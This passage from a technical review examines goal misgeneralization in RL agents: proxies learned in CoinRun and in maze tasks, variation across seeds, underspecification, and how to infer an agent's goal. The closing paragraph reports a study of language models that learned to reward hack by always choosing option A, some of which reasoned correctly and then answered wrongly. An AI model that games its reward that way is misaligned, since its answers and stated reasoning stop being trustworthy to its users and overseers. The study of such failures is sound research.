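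In pairs with a clear preference, the full model identifies the preferred object 79% of the time. The Elo scores do so about 90% of the time, but they draw on the agent's other choices, whereas the model uses only the description of the agent's training. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Some agents must have valued particular combinations, because giving each agent a separate value for every feature results in a loss of 0.125, clearly worse than the 0.092 when each agent has a separate value for every object.

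### Why shape won here and colour in the yellow-line maze

Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to prefer colour in the yellow-line maze, but Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more. They attribute this to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, and cite earlier experiments with image classifiers.

*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) tested which of three objects a small convolutional network treated as most similar to a given one. Before training, the network picked the object with the same colour 42% of the time, the same shape 38% and the same texture 20%. It developed a strong preference for shape after training on categories defined by shape, with as few as six examples in each of eight categories. Networks trained on categories defined by colour came to prefer colour,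 and needed less data to do so.

Ritter and colleagues' image classifiers also developed their preference for shape during training. At the start, the networks chose the same shape only 45% of the time on the main test set.

The experiment closest to Brown and Young's gave the opposite result. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues trained an agent with a convolutional network to follow one-word instructions in a simulated 3D room. They taught it eight words for shapes, eight for colours and some made-up words that each meant one shape in one colour, such as "dax" for a black pencil. When they asked for a dax and offered a blue pencil and a black fork, the agent tended to choose the fork. It favoured shape only after they trained it on 20 shape words and no colour words.

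Using a convolutional network doesn't guarantee that an agent will prefer shape to colour, so something about the mazes or the particular network must also matter. Image resolution may be part of the reason, since the original yellow-line maze often had too few pixels to show an object's shape, whereas Brown and Young drew each object in a cell 16 pixels wide. But resolution can't be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek used maze squares about 13 pixels wide, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

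The choice of objects probably matters more. The finding that shape outweighs colour is an average over several shapes and colours and doesn't hold for every combination. If Brown and Young had trained only on red diamonds, they would have reported a preference for colour. The yellow-line experiments used one trained shape and one trained colour, so their result could arise because lines are hard to recognize or because yellow is easy to detect. Including black in the average also makes colour look weaker, because a black object looks like a wall.

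Colour channels further complicate the comparison. The retraining experiments with the yellow line showed that a preference for colour over shape can depend on which channel an agent uses to detect the object. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, whereas Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use only one. One might therefore expect colour to matter more in their maze, since a blue cross contains none of the red that the agent trained on.

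The floor colour could reverse that expectation. A red cross and a blue cross share no colour channel on a black floor, but on a white floor both appear as the same dark cross in the green channel. An agent that relied on the green channel would treat them alike and so would seem to prefer shape, for much the same reason that agents in the yellow-line maze seemed to prefer colour. Retraining the agents with a different floor colour would test this.

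The networks also differed. The first layer of Brown and Young's network uses filters 8 pixels wide, half the width of an object. A single filter could detect the place where two strokes of a cross meet, which would make crosses easy to learn. This could explain why crosses were so salient and diamonds weren't, but nobody has trained both networks on the same objects. The results show that agents have no general preference for colour or shape, but it is still unclear which of these differences determines what they prefer in each case.

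### One seed for each agent

Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They acknowledge this limitation but argue that the many symmetrical training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. For instance, to measure whether blue persists from the first stage, they averaged over many agents that had trained on something blue and compared them with agents that had trained on another colour. Averaging tends to cancel out random differences between individual runs.

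This argument works well for general patterns, such as the persistence of early goals, but less well for particular features, because crosses are not interchangeable with diamonds, or black with red. The averaging also requires each agent to have started from its own random weights. If all the agents started from the same weights, a quirk of those weights could have made crosses stand out in every run.

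The accuracy of the predictions limits how much the seed can matter. Suppose the seed alone decided, with even odds, which object the agent preferred in a share q of the pairs with a clear preference. Predictions based on training history could be right about at most half of those pairs, so their overall accuracy could not exceed 1 − q/2. The model's predictions were right 79% of the time, so q can be at most about 42%. The true share could be far lower, because some of the errors must come from the model's simplifications.

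A limit of 42% still allows large differences between seeds. If a red-cross agent had an unusual preference, Brown and Young could not tell whether the red cross or the seed had caused it. An agent's preferences may also depend on when its training stops. Ritter and colleagues found that a single network's preference for shape fluctuated during training by up to three times the standard deviation between seeds. Training ten single-stage agents on each of the 12 possible objects would measure the effect of the seed directly. This would take 120 agents, fewer than half as many as Brown and Young trained.

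## What the cases share and how consistent the learned proxies are

In all these cases the agents received correct rewards, but many still learned to pursue something other than the intended goal. The table compares what stayed the same in training, what the agents learned to pursue instead, and what researchers reported about repeated training.

| Case | Constant in training | Proxy learned | Perfect proxy? | Seeds reported | Same proxy each time? |
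|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Moving right | Yes | Number not given; 10 in a replication | Apparently, but no results for single seeds |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Going to the corner | Yes | Number not given | Reportedly |
| Open grid with cheese | Nothing, but cheese in one corner in 40% of episodes | Going to the corner, for part of training | No | 25 | Same phases in 23 |
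| Maze with a yellow line | The only object is yellow and a line | Going to yellow, detected through red or green | Yes | 100 | No |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Collecting surplus keys | No | Number not given | Reportedly |
| Spheres with a partner | Partner always right | Following the partner's order | No | 1 trained agent | Unknown |
| Shields and monsters | Monsters nearly always present | Collecting shields as well as apples | No | 10, minus the best and worst | Only an average |
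| Small grid mazes | Cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, or scarce keys, in most levels | Corner, dish or surplus keys | Only corner and dish, and only with no distinguishing levels | 8, 3 and 5 | Only averages |
| Mazes with coloured shapes | One goal object in each stage | Its shape, its colour or both | Yes, without a distractor | 1 for each of 298 agents | Unknown |

The table contains only failures, so it can't show how often a feature that stayed constant in training leads to failure. Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to fail. They would like to see a more systematic study that varies features that were fixed in training and estimates what fraction cause goal misgeneralization.

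The last column needs similar care, because some of the agreement between agents may only reflect how little researchers looked for differences. The yellow-line maze and the open grid have the clearest results for individual seeds, and both include exceptions. In the cases where agents seem to agree, researchers reported only an average or a general statement that behaviour was consistent.

### A stress test across seeds

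D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification with stress tests, which probe behaviour that an ordinary test on held-out data doesn't cover. They train several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, check that the models score equally well on ordinary data, then compare them on the stress test. If the models behave differently from one another there, that indicates underspecification. If they all get worse by a similar amount, the cause may instead be a conflict between the training data and the intended use.

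Some stress tests measure average performance on a new set of cases, such as CoinRun levels with moved coins. Others, which D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive, change one thing about an example and compare the model's responses. Making the coin invisible was a test of roughly this kind. Contrastive tests can reveal patterns that don't show up in an average.

The yellow-line maze is a clear case of underspecification by this standard. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained every agent long enough to converge, but agents that differed only in their seeds varied in whether they went to a green line or a yellow gem.

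In CoinRun, by contrast, every published agent trained with the coin at the end of the level largely ignored coins elsewhere. The agents all failed in the same way, so the stress test provides no evidence of underspecification.

In CoinRun, an agent that goes to the coin can earn the full reward, and agents trained with a few moved coins showed that the network can learn to do so. This differs from the skin-lesion example that D'Amour and colleagues describe, in which a model had to use the surgeon's ink marks to get the best possible score. Running right might still have earned slightly more in practice, because an agent that steers by the coin will sometimes fail to recognize it, a mistake that can't affect an agent that simply runs right.

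Seeds may also agree because the inductive bias is strong enough to lead them all to the same goal, even though the training levels leave the goal open. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence against underspecification, although variation between seeds is good evidence of it.

The two readings are compatible if one separates the environment from the whole training pipeline, which also includes the network and the training method. D'Amour and colleagues apply the term "underspecified" to pipelines. If CoinRun training practically always returns an agent that runs right, then the pipeline may be well determined even though the environment isn't. (They also define underspecification by whether the model has many distinct ways to reach the same score. By that wording, the CoinRun pipeline is underspecified too.)

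A wider stress test would vary more than the seed. D'Amour and colleagues mention initialization schemes and step-size schedules, which developers often choose for convenience. The published CoinRun runs already cover two training algorithms and several networks, which suggests that many set-ups share the bias towards running right. But in the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the wrong goal much more likely just by giving agents extra copies of the grid that showed the dish. Varying only the seed would not have revealed this effect.

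If the bias determines which proxy an agent learns, the next agent trained in the same way will probably behave like the first, but if the seed determines it, developers need to test every agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly warn that an explanation of behaviour may be true of one trained network and false of the same network retrained with another seed.

### How finely to describe a proxy

Whether agents have learned the same proxy depends on how precisely one describes it. Most of the 100 yellow-line agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, so "go to the yellow object" describes their behaviour well. But the agents apparently differed in which colour channel they used to detect yellow, which showed only in tests with other colours.

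Any claim that agents agree is relative to the tests they have taken, because another test could reveal a difference between them. CoinRun agents agree in ignoring the coin, for example, but some might move right while others head for the wall. Separately trained networks are unlikely to respond identically to every possible image, so if every difference counted, no two agents would share a goal.

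Shah and colleagues give an example in which the goals are explicit. A simple program learns a user's taste in flights by searching for weights on cost, number of stops and flying at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. In the training examples she always took the non-stop flight, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well. A program that learns those weights then books an expensive night flight.

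Weights of 0.999, −5 and 2 would also explain that booking. They are technically a different goal, but they would almost never lead to a different flight. Changing the weight on cost from −1 to 1 matters much more, because the program would then favor expensive flights. A sensible comparison of goals would ignore differences that rarely affect a choice.

A neural network has no such list of weights to read, but the scores that Brown and Young calculated from each agent's choices could serve a similar purpose. One could compare two seeds by their scores or by how many of the 276 pairs of objects the agents disagree about. Disagreement on 28 pairs, for example, would be about 10%. Some of that would be noise, since Brown and Young ran only 100 mazes for each pair. Testing one agent twice would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

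### Inferring a goal from a path

Langosco and colleagues offer a more general method in their definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares goal-directed agents with "devices" that follow a fixed rule. For each reward function R, they consider the probability L(R) that an agent pursuing R would take the observed path. They combine this with a prior, q(R), which describes how plausible each reward function was before anyone saw the path:

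$$\text{probability of } R \text{ given the path} = \frac{q(R)\,L(R)}{\sum_{R'} q(R')\,L(R')}.$$

The denominator, shown as $p_{\rm agt}$ in the table below, is the path's average probability over all possible goals. The result is a probability for each goal. One could then treat two agents as having the same goal if their paths make the same reward functions probable.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a grid where each possible goal is to reach a particular square, and all the squares are equally plausible goals at the start. The hypothetical agent makes the best move towards its goal, except that it moves at random with probability ε, and the calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1. The device detects only the kind of square in front of it and responds to each kind in a fixed way, again with some random moves.

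| Path | $-\log p_{\rm agt}$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| To the goal in its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a more probable path. The last column shows only that some goal explains the path better than a fixed rule does, so its value is the same for paths to the goal's old and new locations. Identifying that goal requires comparing the squares.

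For example, suppose an agent makes ten moves. All ten are the best moves for reaching square A, but only eight of them are best for reaching square B. If there is one best move at each step and a random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, the probabilities of the path under the two goals are proportional to

$$\int_0^1 \left(1-\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon\right)^{10} d\varepsilon \approx 0.12 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 \left(1-\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon\right)^{8}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon\right)^{2} d\varepsilon \approx 0.0003.$$

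The path is about 400 times as probable under A, so two moves are enough for a fairly confident answer. But if all ten moves were best for both squares, even a thousand such paths would provide no evidence either way. CoinRun levels with a solid end wall have this problem, because the same moves take an agent to the right and to the wall.

The method can find only goals on its list. The grid's list contains single squares, so it excludes goals such as "go to anything yellow" or "go to the cheese if it is near the corner, and otherwise to the corner". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. They also call the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system made of several agents doesn't fit naturally into either category.

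CoinRun, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, might not meet the formal definition. The fixed rule "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" needs no goal, and it could explain the agent's path, including its passage through the end wall, as well as any goal could. Whether CoinRun meets the definition depends on which rules count as devices and how plausible each one is, and Langosco and colleagues didn't do the calculation for it.

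Shah and colleagues define goals purely by behaviour, which avoids this difficulty but also ties goals to a setting. An agent can have several goals that fit its behaviour in training, only some of which will still fit in the test. Under this definition, two agents can share all their training goals and have different test goals.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose that a share p of training runs would produce a different proxy from the rest. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all produce the usual proxy is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

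$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all in agreement | Upper bound on the share that would differ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

When all n runs learn the same proxy and n is more than about 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of exceptions is close to 3/n. Three matching runs are weak evidence of consistency, because if agents split evenly between two proxies, three runs would still all agree a quarter of the time. Ruling out an exception rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without an exception.

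Long training times help to explain why so many experiments used only a few seeds. Each run by Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours on a GPU, so 299 runs would take one GPU more than a year. In the simplified yellow-line maze, where a run takes 40 minutes, the same number would take just over eight days.

The formula applies only if someone has checked every run. An average, such as the one for the ten CoinRun seeds in Shah and colleagues' replication, doesn't show that anyone has. Even if all ten agents ignored the coin, as many as 26% of future runs might produce agents that seek it.

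Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a white line, only Agent-439 skilfully pursued the white gem. This one exception raises the upper bound on the exception rate from 0.6% to about 0.9%. That rate is for one particular oddity, so the share of agents that are unusual in some way must be higher.

### Why some proxies win

Many explanations of why seeds agree rely on simplicity. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) argues that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it. With three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and training should be more likely to end on the surface. In the shield game, training would then be more likely to produce "collect shields and apples" than "collect shields while there are monsters, and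 collect apples". The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiments, but Elliott and colleagues later found that agents in the open grid did learn simpler policies first.

Judging a goal's simplicity from a description in words is risky. In CoinRun, the intended goal was just to get the coin, which takes no more words to describe than going to the end of the level. The post instead compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", which is longer because it contains the first description. Running right could be simpler because the agent doesn't have to find a target. The same is true of going to a fixed corner, compared with going to cheese that could be anywhere.

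This explanation can't account for the yellow-line maze, where an agent makes the same moves in training whether it looks for yellow, for lines or for light in the red channel. Perhaps agents trained from different seeds learn the same proxy when it takes much less skill than the intended goal, and different proxies when the candidates take the same skill. The cases in the table fit this, but the yellow-line maze also had by far the most seeds and the most varied tests. Similar testing might show that CoinRun agents differ just as much.

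The related idea that agents learn proxies based on simpler features is hard to test, because one can always say afterwards that whatever the network learned was simpler for it. The dish task provides better evidence, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues made one cue easier to use and agents then relied on it more. Colour and shape are harder to rank by simplicity, since neither is simpler for every network and object. To predict the outcome, researchers would need to measure how easily a network learns each feature before training it on both.

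Another suggestion is that agents learn proxies that they achieve more often than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience often did better on the true reward when they trained on a proxy reward. Those agents received the proxy reward, whereas the agents in the keys-and-chests task received no reward for keys. Frequency might still matter there by affecting the critic's estimates, but nobody has reported checking that. Frequency also can't explain cases where agents achieve the proxy and the goal equally often in training, as in CoinRun, where an agent that reaches the end of a training level has also reached the coin.

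A commenter on the forum post suggests that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how many parameters those things fix. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for an idealized learner that mixes several fixed policies and changes only their weights during training. The weights of policies that earn less than the maximum reward shrink toward zero. Among policies that earn the maximum, the one that starts with more weight gains weight faster, so its lead keeps increasing.

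Suppose two policies each earn a reward of 1 and start with weights of 30% and 20%, while a policy that earns nothing has the other 50%. By the time the third policy's weight has fallen to 1%, the other two have about 82% and 17%, so a small head start has nearly decided between two policies with equal rewards. Most seeds should produce the same policy if the head start comes from the network's design, but the result should vary between seeds if it comes from random initialization. Real training also changes the policies themselves, though. In Barzdukas and colleagues' basic experiment, the two policies earned different rewards, so it doesn't test this part of the theory.

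Language models trained by reinforcement learning also differ in whether they learn the proxy. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained ten models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems whose correct answer was always option A. Choosing A was therefore a perfect proxy for solving the problem. When the correct answer could be in any position, several of the models chose A more than 90% of the time, while the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly went on solving the problems. Some models kept the skill but didn't use it to answer. Another language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly and then chose a wrong option in about 66% of the test problems. The strength and timing of the shift towards A varied with the seed as well as the model. All the runs of a given model began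 from the same pretrained weights, which might give them the same head start. But with only three seeds, up to 63% of runs could differ even if all three agreed.
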